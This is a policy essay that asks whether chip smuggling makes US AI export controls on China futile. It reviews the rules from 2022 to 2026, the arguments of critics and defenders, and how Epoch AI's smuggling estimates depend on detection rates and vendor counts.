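# Does smuggling make AI chip export controls futile?

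## What the controls restrict and how chips get past them

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government licence before selling, re-exporting or transferring certain processors to certain countries, companies or uses. They have applied to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules, which most affect Nvidia, the Californian company that designs most of the world's AI chips. Large numbers of controlled chips have still reached China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives a central estimate equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025. Some critics conclude that the controls are pointless. Defenders reply that imperfect controls can still make compute, the processing capacity for training and running AI models, scarcer, more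 expensive or slower to arrive. Assessing these arguments requires knowing what the rules cover, when they took effect, and which of the chips that Chinese companies use were obtained in breach of them.

### AI chips and how analysts count them

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the work in a modern AI model. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was first developed for video games. AI companies use these chips for training and inference. Training builds a model by processing enormous quantities of text or other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, a little at each step. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers or actions, and demand for it grows as more people use the model and give it longer tasks.

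Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips. In January 2025 BIS set a regulatory threshold for models at 10^26 training operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). An H100 at its peak performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that suffices for much AI work. One chip would therefore need 5 × 10^10 seconds, or about 1,600 years, to reach the threshold. Ten thousand chips would need 58 days at peak speed, or nearly five months at 40% of peak, which is closer to what engineers achieve in practice. The chips must also exchange results constantly, so operators join them into a cluster with very fast links to keep the processors from sitting idle.

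Inference is easier to split up than training, because separate groups of chips can serve separate users. But one chip is seldom enough for a large model. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the operator needs thirteen chips just to hold the model.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI defines the unit by dense 8-bit operations per second, so a chip half as fast as an H100 on that measure counts as half an H100e. "Dense" means the figure isn't raised by a shortcut that skips over zeros. By Epoch's conversion, 400 of Nvidia's A100s, from the generation before the H100, equal 126 H100e, while one B200, from the later Blackwell generation, equals more than two.

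The unit leaves out memory and networking, which matter for the chips at issue in China. The H200 is essentially an H100 with larger and faster memory, so it counts as one H100e even though it runs big models noticeably better. The H800, which Nvidia made for China, is an H100 with slower links. It also counts as one, though a large cluster of H800s is harder to use well. The distortion is probably worst for the H20, also made for China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful than the H200, which would make it about a sixth of an H100e. But Nvidia optimised the H20 for inference and gave it fast memory. A chip generating a model's answer spends much of its time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory, so for that job an H20 is worth much more than a sixth of an H100. A total in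 H100e is therefore a reasonable first guide to how much training a stock of chips could support, if someone can network them together, but a poorer guide to how many users it could serve.

### The rules from October 2022 to January 2026

The first controls, which BIS announced on 7 October 2022, required licences for advanced computing chips, items bound for Chinese supercomputers, and much of the equipment for making advanced chips. The rule covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the speed but had slower links, and sold them lawfully to China. The A800's chip-to-chip link ran at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 600 for the A100. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model.

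The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap a year later, in October 2023. According to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), the new rules dropped the test of link speed and required a licence for any chip that exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new limit on "performance density", meaning processing power relative to the chip's area. Without the second limit, a manufacturer could have sold several small chips to do the work of one large one. The rules also applied the licence requirement to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it took delivery, so it could no longer lawfully avoid the requirement by buying through a foreign subsidiary. Nvidia then designed three more chips below the new thresholds, the most important of which was the H20.

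Nvidia could export the H20 without a licence until 9 April 2025, when the government told the company it would need one. According to Nvidia's securities filing (Nvidia (2025)), the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Counts in H100e don't measure either property. The order also applied to AMD's comparable chip, the MI308, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, Fortune (2025) reported. In July the administration said it would approve licences for both chips. It did so in August, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. People usually call this the lifting of the H20 ban, but the licence requirement stayed in place and the government began approving applications. The trade did not recover, because Beijing then restricted H20 imports.

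In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, then its second-best AI chip, in exchange for a 25% payment to the US government. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) says the administration did this by changing the licensing rule and collecting the money as a tariff when the chips entered the United States for inspection on their way from Taiwan.

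Until 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell advanced chips to China under a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption with case-by-case review for chips below two limits. The first is a "total processing performance" of 21,000, calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores just under 16,000 and a B200 more than twice that. The second is a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. Sellers must certify that exports will not delay American orders, and that shipments of a product to China will not exceed half of what they have shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips,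 and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

The relaxation applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Exports of the same H200s to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, for example, still face the presumption of denial. In late February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s under the policy, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The first licences came in the spring.

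### Four sources of compute

Chinese companies now use smuggled chips, legally purchased chips, Chinese-made chips and computing rented abroad. US law has treated these sources quite differently and has changed how it treats most of them, so it is a mistake to count them all as "leakage", as much public argument does.

Smuggling is the physical movement of controlled chips into China in breach of US export law. The set of chips this covers has changed with the rules. Shipping H20s to Shanghai without a licence was legal in March 2025 but a violation in May. Intermediaries in third countries obtain chips by making false claims about who will use them, and the chips then go on to China. Epoch AI distinguishes between this diversion of chips out of lawful supply chains and their resale inside China, where dealers can sell them legally and fairly openly.

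Lawful purchases include the licensed sales of H20s and H200s since 2025. They also include the A800s and H800s that China bought before the October 2023 rules took effect and the H20s it bought before April 2025, none of which needed a licence. DeepSeek's H800s were among these lawful purchases if the company bought them in time. Epoch estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the ban, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. Many critics think BIS set its thresholds too high or was too slow to lower them, but better policing of smugglers would not have stopped sales that the government permitted.

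Remote access means renting time on chips in a data centre outside China. BIS had long advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the user, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres in countries such as Singapore could therefore buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers. However, BIS interpreted its existing rules as requiring an exporter to get a licence if the Chinese company was the real purchaser or took more than half of a data centre's computing. WilmerHale calls the wider legal position "less settled" than that of direct sales, so for the years before 2026 one can say little more than that remote access was "generally permitted", as Epoch puts it. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would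 have restricted remote access through a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A new rule did require a licence for large-scale rental to Chinese companies, but only from 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The remaining source is domestic production, chiefly Huawei's Ascend chips. The US government cannot license sales between Chinese companies, so it restricts the inputs: chipmaking equipment since 2022 and, since December 2024, the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. In May 2025 BIS said that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in violation of US controls, and warned that anyone who used them would also be in violation. The Congressional Research Service adds that Huawei used other design firms as a cover to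 get Ascend chips made at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's. Those TSMC-made chips reached China unlawfully, but a count of smuggled Nvidia chips will miss them.

### What the controls are for

Whether smuggling defeats the controls depends on what they were supposed to achieve, and officials have given more than one answer.

The first aim was denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), which introduced the controls, described keeping sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services. It listed weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions, autonomous weapons and surveillance among the uses of concern. This aim is the most exposed to smuggling because some military projects may need only a few hundred chips, too few to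 matter to a company training a leading model.

Delay is a looser standard, because a policy with that aim can succeed even while chips are getting through, if they are too few or too late. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs summarised the December 2024 rules as an attempt to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its semiconductor industry. The Congressional Research Service likewise describes the purpose of the controls since 2018 as sustaining an American lead while slowing China.

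Officials have also worried about the size of clusters. The 2022 rules explicitly covered supercomputers, and the government told Nvidia it was restricting the H20 because the chips might end up in one. On this view, a thousand chips scattered among small buyers matter much less than a thousand that are part of a much larger cluster in one building.

Analysts cite two further aims more than officials do. One is to make compute more expensive for Chinese companies, which get less for their money if they have to pay smugglers or use worse chips. This aim does not appear in the BIS announcements of 2022 and 2023. The other is to limit how much AI China can run, as distinct from how good a model it can train. Officials have not described this aim in quite those terms either, but the H20 order did in practice restrict a chip whose main strength was inference, and a cap on total shipments, such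 as the one in the January 2026 rule, limits inference along with other uses.

By 2026 the official purpose of the controls had changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the conditions in the January rule should ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States, a far weaker goal than denial. In a BIS press release, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, defended the H200 sales by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

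## The argument from leakage to futility, and what would prove it

The claim that smuggling makes the controls futile takes several steps, and people who agree on the conclusion often rely on different ones. Laid out in order, the argument runs:

1. AI chips are small and valuable, and factories turn them out by the million, so no government can stop them all at a border.
2. Enough of them therefore reach China.
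3. Those that arrive suffice for what the buyers want to do.
4. So the controls achieve nothing, and the United States bears their costs for no return.

The first step has the best evidence. Barath Harithas compared chips with the machines that make them in *From Reaction to Strategy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Washington think tank where he then worked. He notes that Nvidia shipped over a million leading-edge chips in 2023, at about $40,000 each, and that 609 of them, worth about $24 million, fit in one freight box. That year the Dutch company ASML sold 53 of its most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Each cost $350 million and filled 13 truck-sized containers, and Harithas sees far less evidence that anyone smuggles them.

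In *The Economics of Compute Export Controls*, the economist Tom Hwang (2026) argues that the incentive to smuggle grows with the price gap a barrier creates. He compares chips with alcohol under Prohibition and with the South Korean dramas that reach North Korea on USB drives. The comparison with dramas makes the argument look stronger than it is, because people can copy a drama endlessly once a single drive gets through, whereas a smuggled chip adds only one chip to China's stock.

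For the second step, Kozlowskyj (2026) argues in *AI Chip Smuggling* that smugglers have systematically evaded the controls, citing two prosecutions in March 2026. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, likewise finds a "sustained and adaptive ability" to acquire restricted chips. Both are probably right that smuggling is persistent, but we can't judge whether it supplies "enough" chips without specifying what the chips are for.

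That makes the third step the hardest to establish. Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* reported in July 2024 that the smuggled quantities were too small for a technology giant but could supply a start-up or a small research institute. In autumn 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, had argued that limiting smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year would significantly hinder China's development of leading models. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggling has since exceeded that target by a factor of about a thousand.

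Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made the boldest claim that China already has enough compute, and his claim doesn't depend on smuggling. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that China already had more than the threshold of compute needed for the dangerous uses Patel was worried about. He credited Huawei's output, abundant energy and clever algorithms. Patel replied that there is no threshold, because any extra compute lets a company train a better model or run more copies of it. If Patel is right, each chip a buyer fails to get reduces what it can do, however many it already has. Patel cites leaders of Chinese AI companies who describe compute as their bottleneck, and their complaints support his view.

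Huang is blunter about the fourth step. In October 2025, Fortune reported him saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95% to zero, and that he couldn't imagine any policymaker thinking that was a good idea. Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, arguing that a lead of six or nine months would hardly decide a conflict between the two countries. That argument is about the value of a lead, so it could be correct even if nobody had ever smuggled a chip.

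### *Whack-a-Chip* and Tencent's code

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) has "futility" in its subtitle, but smuggling is a small part of its case. The researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese technology company Tencent released with accompanying code in November 2024. According to Tencent's technical report, *Hunyuan-Large* (2024), the model has 389 billion parameters but activates only 52 billion at a time. This design, called a mixture of experts, saves computation by sending each piece of text through only a few parts of the model.

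Gupta and colleagues tried to work out by elimination which chips Tencent had used, based on the code. The code uses a communications library that works only with Nvidia chips, which rules out AMD. It uses a 16-bit number format that Nvidia first supported in the A100's generation, which rules out anything older. It also enables a feature that lets chips in different servers read one another's memory directly, which Nvidia offers only on data-centre products, so gaming cards are ruled out too. The settings suggested servers of eight chips each, probably on Tencent's own premises, since cloud customers can rarely tune a network so finely.

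The method can't narrow the candidates any further, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. The remaining chips don't differ in any feature that the code would reveal, so it can't distinguish a lawful H20 from a prohibited H100. For their main claim, that Tencent trained the model on H20s, they relied on a statement in the explanatory file published with the code. A copy of that file on the software index Ecosyste.ms describes the released training framework as a tool for fine-tuning, which means adjusting a finished model. Code that Tencent published so that others could adjust its model is weak evidence of how Tencent built it. The H20 claim may well be true, but the paper doesn't establish it independently.

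There is even less direct evidence of restricted chips. The paper on another Tencent model mentions A100s, which Chinese companies could legally buy until October 2022. A paper on a video-game generator, which its team had earlier announced as a Tencent project, mentions eight H100s, about one server's worth. Gupta and colleagues list ways Chinese companies might have obtained such chips (stockpiling, illegal markets, subsidiaries, rental) but don't trace these particular ones, and they concede that illegal purchases supply chips only "in limited amounts".

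Most of the paper is about software. Training in the 16-bit format can be up to 2.5 times as fast as in the older 32-bit one. Microsoft's DeepSpeed library splits a model that is too big for one chip across many. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory against the H100's usual 80, which helps with large models. The paper concludes that better software can overcome any control based on hardware thresholds.

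The paper makes this look easier than it was by rating the H20 at three-quarters of an H100's performance. The estimate behind the H20's H100-equivalent value puts it nearer a sixth. On that estimate, Tencent would have needed several times as many chips as the paper's rating implies, or several times as long, and the paper reports neither the number of chips nor the length of the run. The techniques are also public, and several came from American companies, so a lab with ten times the chips can use them too. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy organisation, told the national-security site The Cipher Brief that efficiency can't substitute for raw compute at the frontier, or the reverse, because developers there need both.

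*Whack-a-Chip* does show fairly well that BIS set thresholds that left useful chips legal. That finding concerns the thresholds rather than smuggling. The paper's conclusion is milder than its subtitle. It calls the controls "leaky proxies" for what Washington cares about, and proposes that the government train models on constrained hardware itself to learn what China could achieve on particular dangerous tasks.

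Five months later the government imposed the licence requirement on the H20. Gupta and colleagues had expected chipmakers to respond to any tightening with new chips just under the limit, but no such chip restored Nvidia's sales, and by October 2025 Huang was describing the company as "100% out of China". Beijing's own restrictions were partly responsible. Gupta and colleagues' point about efficiency has held up better. Tencent's later model Hy3 activates 21 billion parameters at a time, fewer than half as many as Hunyuan-Large. vLLM's *Hy3* (2026), a guide to running the model, lists a single server with eight H200s or eight high-memory H20s as sufficient to run a copy. This doesn't show what hardware Tencent used to train it.

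### CSIS and Chatham House on circumvention

Two policy institutes make broader versions of the argument, and both treat smuggling as the lesser problem. In CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell start with leakage, noting that chips are easy to conceal, while chipmaking equipment is heavy and hard to install. They cite the roughly two million chip components that Huawei obtained from TSMC through front companies, and a ring that allegedly bought $390 million worth of servers under false pretences. Because such cases came to light by chance, they infer that the hidden trade is larger. That inference is sound, but it doesn't establish how much larger.

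Shivakumar and colleagues think China's effort to make its own chips matters more than smuggling. Controls work only while the United States and its allies have technology that China needs, and they expect that period to be short. They also find little encouragement in the Cold War. The technologies that the West kept from the Soviet Union were often bulky and slow to change, and the two sides traded little, whereas Chinese and American supply chains are now hard to disentangle. They still think it makes sense to keep the most advanced chip technology from China, but they regard the controls as a short-term palliative and want large public investment in American chipmaking alongside them.

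Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will largely fail to slow China, and "not just" because of smuggling. Its more important reason, which Gupta and colleagues also give, is that developers keep finding ways to get more from less hardware. It argues that people will circumvent any single point of control, so governments should combine several, including checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud. But it also accepts that the controls limit the compute available to Chinese companies. On that evidence the controls have some effect, and the dispute is over how much that effect matters.

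So the critics with the most developed arguments mostly don't prove the third step. They argue instead that China can manage without the missing chips.

### The case that a control can leak and still bind

Some of the strongest warnings about smuggling come from people who want tighter controls. In *AI Chip Smuggling is the Default, not the Exception*, Erich Grunewald accepts the second step almost in full, yet concludes that the United States should strengthen the controls and eliminate the smuggling. Announcing a working paper by Grunewald and Tim Fist, CNAS (2025) said that smuggling had probably reached a scale that "significantly undermines" American policy. A policy can be undermined and still have some effect, and in arguing for better enforcement, Grunewald and Fist assume that the controls have an effect worth protecting.

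James Sanders, a researcher at CNAS, told The Cipher Brief that the controls remain effective even at today's level of smuggling, because they impose a large extra cost on China's AI development that American companies don't pay. He thinks technology that verifies a chip's location could reduce smuggling to negligible levels if Washington had the will. In the same interview, Rasser said the controls should make evasion costly, risky and limited in scale, though he doesn't expect them to stop it.

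*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, goes further. It argues that smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches, at a markup and without warranties, so no buyer can count on the steady supply that large training runs require. If that were true, the third step would fail for the most ambitious buyers however many chips crossed the border. But some buyers evidently get more than small batches. Harithas had already cited reports of bulk orders worth more than $100 million, and Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, which also defends the controls, refers to an indictment involving $2.5 billion worth of goods.

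Supporters of the controls also risk making their claim impossible to disprove. If the controls succeed whenever they make chips any harder or more expensive to get, almost no amount of smuggling could count as failure. Both sides need a standard that evidence could contradict.

### The share that still arrives

For the quantity of compute, the standard has to be a comparison with what China would have had otherwise. Let D be the compute that China would have bought from abroad without controls, and H0 what it would have made at home. With the controls in place, let L be licensed and other lawful imports, S smuggled chips and H home-made ones. Measure all five in H100-equivalents over the same years. Then

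share that still arrives = (L + S + H) / (D + H0)

A share near 1 means the controls have made almost no difference to how much compute China gets, while a share near zero means they have kept nearly all of it out. The formula leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Including them would require a term on each side, because some companies would rent even if they could buy.

The share equals 1 only when L + S + (H − H0) = D, meaning that lawful imports, smuggling and *additional* home production together replace everything China would have bought. Smuggling could do this by itself only if S were about as large as D − L, the whole gap that the controls opened in lawful trade. A large S therefore doesn't prove futility, because D may be much larger. The CSIS argument and Huang's in effect depend on additional home production, H − H0, instead. If L fills the gap, the cause is licensing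 rather than leakage.

H − H0 is hard to estimate because controls push it in both directions. Restrictions on Nvidia give Huawei customers it might not have won, while restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit what Huawei can produce. FDD points out that Beijing has been funding a domestic chip industry since 2014, so H0 should include a good part of today's output. The difference also depends on which rules the comparison removes. Lifting only the chip controls would leave Huawei short of equipment and competing with Nvidia.

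D is harder to estimate, since nobody can observe purchases that never happened. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* reports that China accounted for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue before the first controls and 13% by 2025. Applying the 22% share to Nvidia's later sales would assume that Chinese demand would have kept pace with an American boom that few people foresaw. The fall from 95% to zero that Huang cites is in Nvidia's share of the Chinese market, so it doesn't show the size of that market.

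Other factors also affect D. Chinese companies hoard chips when they expect new restrictions, so past purchases may overstate ordinary demand. Beijing has discouraged purchases of American chips even when Washington allowed them, and D would have been lower if it had done the same without the controls. TSMC's capacity is also limited, so some Chinese orders would have displaced American ones. Hwang cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that with no chip exports the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI compute produced in 2026 as China. With unrestricted H200 sales, that advantage could shrink to as little as 1.2 times. If D is close to the size this implies, even a very large S would leave the share well below 1.

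Limiting the quantity of chips is also only one of the aims that officials and analysts have given for the controls. The other aims need different evidence, because the controls could achieve some of them even if the smuggled share is high, or fail even if it is low.

| Aim | What would show that leakage had defeated it |
|---|---|
| Keep chips from the military | Military users get the few hundred chips a project needs, whatever the national total |
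| Delay China's progress | Chinese companies reach a given level of compute about as early as they would have without controls |
| Limit cluster size | Some Chinese company builds clusters as large as those it would have bought openly |
| Raise the cost | Chinese buyers pay roughly the world price for the same computing |
| Limit how widely China runs AI | Chinese companies serve as many users, with models as large, as they otherwise would |

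For example, China might end a three-year period with all the compute it would have had without the controls, but have received most of it two years late. The share would be 1, even though the controls had delayed China substantially.

### Two bad inferences from the black market

Smuggling doesn't by itself show that the controls failed, just as tax evasion doesn't show that a tax raises no money. Assuming that it does is the most common mistake, and Quartz came close to making it when it wrote that a thriving black market had made the policy debate "largely academic". A finance ministry asks how much of the tax due it collects, and for chips the amount due is D.

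A percentage can mislead in the same way if it has the wrong denominator. The alleged diversions in Epoch AI's database come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, a quarter of the compute that China had legally imported or made at home. This ratio of S to L + H measures how much smuggling mattered to China's supply, but not how much compute the controls kept out. The ratio can rise because the controls reduce lawful imports, even if smugglers move no more chips than before. CNAS (2025) noted that smuggled chips might make up a much larger part of China's new compute after the April 2025 restriction on the H20. Part of that increase would come from the loss of lawful imports.

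FDD makes the opposite mistake when it claims that a black market "proves that export controls bite". Asia Society's essay similarly calls the use of inferior chips or foreign rental "direct evidence" of the friction that the controls were meant to create. A black market does show that some buyers can't lawfully get what they want at the ordinary price, but it doesn't show how much the controls constrain them. The controls would be a nuisance if smugglers charged 2% extra and delivered any quantity within a week, but a serious constraint if smugglers charged double and delivered a tenth of what buyers asked for. The disappearance of smuggling wouldn't settle the question either, since it could mean that enforcement had become excellent, that Washington was licensing freely, or that Huawei's chips had become good enough that buyers no longer needed smuggled ones.

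## How much is smuggled, and how the estimates are made

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, the S in the formula above. Dealers hide their suppliers, and American chip companies often don't know where their products end up. Outsiders can't easily fill the gap, according to Grunewald and Fist (2025) in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. Independent researchers exposed the flow of Western chips to Russia's army because Ukrainian soldiers collected Russian equipment, but nobody in China has a comparable reason to hand over smuggled servers. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments also reportedly limit what BIS can investigate in China.

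Researchers have therefore had to extrapolate from court papers, news reports and advertisements. Epoch AI has published the most detailed estimate. It estimates the number of smuggled chips once from diversion and once from resale, then averages the two answers, since every smuggled chip must go through both. Both calculations are Monte Carlo simulations. Epoch sets a plausible range for each number it doesn't know, and a computer repeatedly draws random values from those ranges and calculates a result each time. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%.

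### Twelve alleged cases

Epoch AI lists twelve alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts it knows failed. They range from a college student with six A100s to a scheme involving about 80,000 chips. Together they come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Super Micro (about 141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed (about 111,000) account for nearly nine-tenths of that H100e total, and the other ten cases add up to roughly 30,000.

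Super Micro Computer is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On 19 March 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of three people connected with it, including a co-founder, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle AI chips to Chinese customers. Prosecutors did not name the company itself, according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). They allege that the defendants diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to a pass-through company, which was sending them on to China. They give a figure for arrivals in China only for April and May 2025, $510 million worth of servers, but also claim that brokers diverted "most" of what the pass-through company ordered. Prosecutors still have to prove these charges. In July 2025 a Financial Times report, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after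 Trump export controls*, had described Super Micro's logo on servers advertised in China. The company said then that it complied strictly with export controls and took action against partners who didn't.

The Megaspeed case rests on a discrepancy between two chip counts rather than on traced shipments. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, according to the Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI uses, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch's figure of 50,000 allegedly smuggled chips is the difference. Some of them could have been in transit, in storage or at sites missing from Nvidia's catalogue. C4ADS (2026) found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. US authorities have opened a criminal investigation, and Singapore is looking into alleged false declarations about server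 purchases, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. Singaporean authorities questioned a former Megaspeed executive but could not find enough evidence to charge her.

The best-supported large entry in the database, 1,776 H100s for a company called Hao Global, is much smaller than either of these and well under 1% of the alleged total. Epoch takes the figure from a plea deal, which indicates that the chips reached China.

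### Why the detection rate drives the result

To get from allegations to a total, Epoch makes two corrections that pull in opposite directions. Some allegations are false or concern chips that never arrived, which lowers the figure. Much smuggling never comes to light, which raises it. In outline:

smuggled total = (alleged diversions × share that really reached China) / detection rate

The detection rate is the share of all smuggled compute that becomes known through prosecutions or reporting. If every allegation were true, a rate of 80% would mean about 353,000 H100e had been smuggled, a rate of 25% about 1.1 million, and a rate of 10% about 2.8 million.

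Epoch AI's own estimate for this side is much lower, with a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million, because it discounts the allegations before dividing. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips, went to China. It then subtracts about 20% for inaccurate reporting. At the midpoint of each range, Super Micro contributes about 106,000 H100e, Megaspeed 56,000 and the smaller cases 30,000, which leaves a total of about 153,000 after the 20% reduction.

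| Detection rate | All allegations true (282,000 H100e) | After discounts (153,000 H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 25% | 1.13 million | 612,000 |
| 10% | 2.82 million | 1.53 million |

The right-hand column is a rough reconstruction because it uses midpoints, while the simulation draws from whole ranges. Its results are still fairly close to Epoch's published median and interval. The detection rate affects the estimate much more than doubts about any one case. Removing Megaspeed would cut the estimate at a 25% detection rate from 612,000 to about 430,000, while lowering the rate from 80% to 10% multiplies the estimate by eight.

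Epoch's main text gives this rate a 90% interval of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The difference mainly affects the low end of the estimate, and affects it less than the other uncertainties do.

The choice of 25% matters much more, and the evidence for it is indirect. Epoch was influenced by detection rates for other hidden offences, 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier deals. That seems reasonable, but the share of offences detected may differ from the share of smuggled compute detected. If large schemes are easier to notice than small ones, the known cases could account for well over a quarter of the smuggled compute.

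Delays in disclosure, on the other hand, can make estimates too low. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the pass-through company in the Super Micro case long before the case became public, and other investigations may now be under way but not yet public. In October 2026, six months after Epoch published its estimate, federal authorities arrested a man accused of smuggling servers containing $300 million worth of AI chips, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. At the price per unit of computing power that Epoch uses for Super Micro, those chips would amount to about 17,000 H100e.

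Because the method fixes the detection rate at 25%, each newly alleged chip adds as many as four chips to the estimated total. But a new case is also evidence that investigators are finding more of the trade, so the rate should rise too, though no one knows by how much.

### Counting the dealers in China

Epoch's other calculation starts from the number of dealers in China. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Epoch follows CNAS's earlier work in assuming between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024. It widens the range to between 20 and 200 for 2025, when fewer reports gave numbers.

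It then multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells, which it puts at between about 200 and 12,000 a year. For the H20 ban in 2025, it raises the upper limit to an annual rate of 40,000 per vendor, because the Financial Times had reported one dealer selling almost $400 million worth of chips.

A rough calculation for 2024 starts with the geometric midpoint of each range, which gives about 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. Epoch thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, with the users themselves arranging the rest, so dividing by 0.82 gives a total of nearly 150,000. The full simulation gives more weight to very large vendors, one of whom can sell as many chips as seven or eight mid-range vendors. It also assumes that vendors' sales tend to rise and fall together. If sales varied independently, high and low figures would mostly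 cancel out, and the total would look more certain than it is.

This side of the estimate gives a median of about 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The weak point is volume per vendor, which has a range whose top is almost sixty times its bottom. Reporters who photograph a server in a shop have no way to audit the shop's sales. Dealers may exaggerate, and several brokers may offer the same stock. Buyers who arrange their own imports are even harder to observe, so the 82% is largely a judgement.

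Epoch averages the results from the two sides, giving more weight to diversions because indictments contain specific quantities. Despite this weighting, the combined median is 660,000, closer to the higher estimate of 700,000 than to the lower one of 530,000. Both sets of results include a few very high values, and averaging them draw by draw pulls the median up. It also narrows the 90% interval, to between 290,000 and 1.6 million, because a low draw on one side is often averaged with a higher one on the other.

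That narrowing is justified only to the extent that the two sides are independent. Five of the twelve alleged diversions also appear in Epoch's evidence on resale, though these five are small. Epoch also accepts that the servers the Financial Times saw in 2025 may include some from the alleged Super Micro scheme. The published interval is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

### How CNAS and ChinaTalk reached lower figures

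Estimates have risen steeply since the controls began. In October 2023 CNAS guessed that hundreds, or plausibly low thousands, of controlled chips would reach China that year. Its researchers gave a 50% chance that more than 12,500 would get through in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. In written testimony to the House science committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen said there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023. By mid-2024, he noted, journalists at The Information had interviewed people in eight separate smuggling networks, each of which offered evidence of a deal worth more than $100 million.

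In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The estimate was eleven times the number in their earlier scenario. According to CNAS's summary of the paper, they simulated small purchases through shell companies and larger ones through cloud providers acting as fronts. They took the inputs from known cases where possible.

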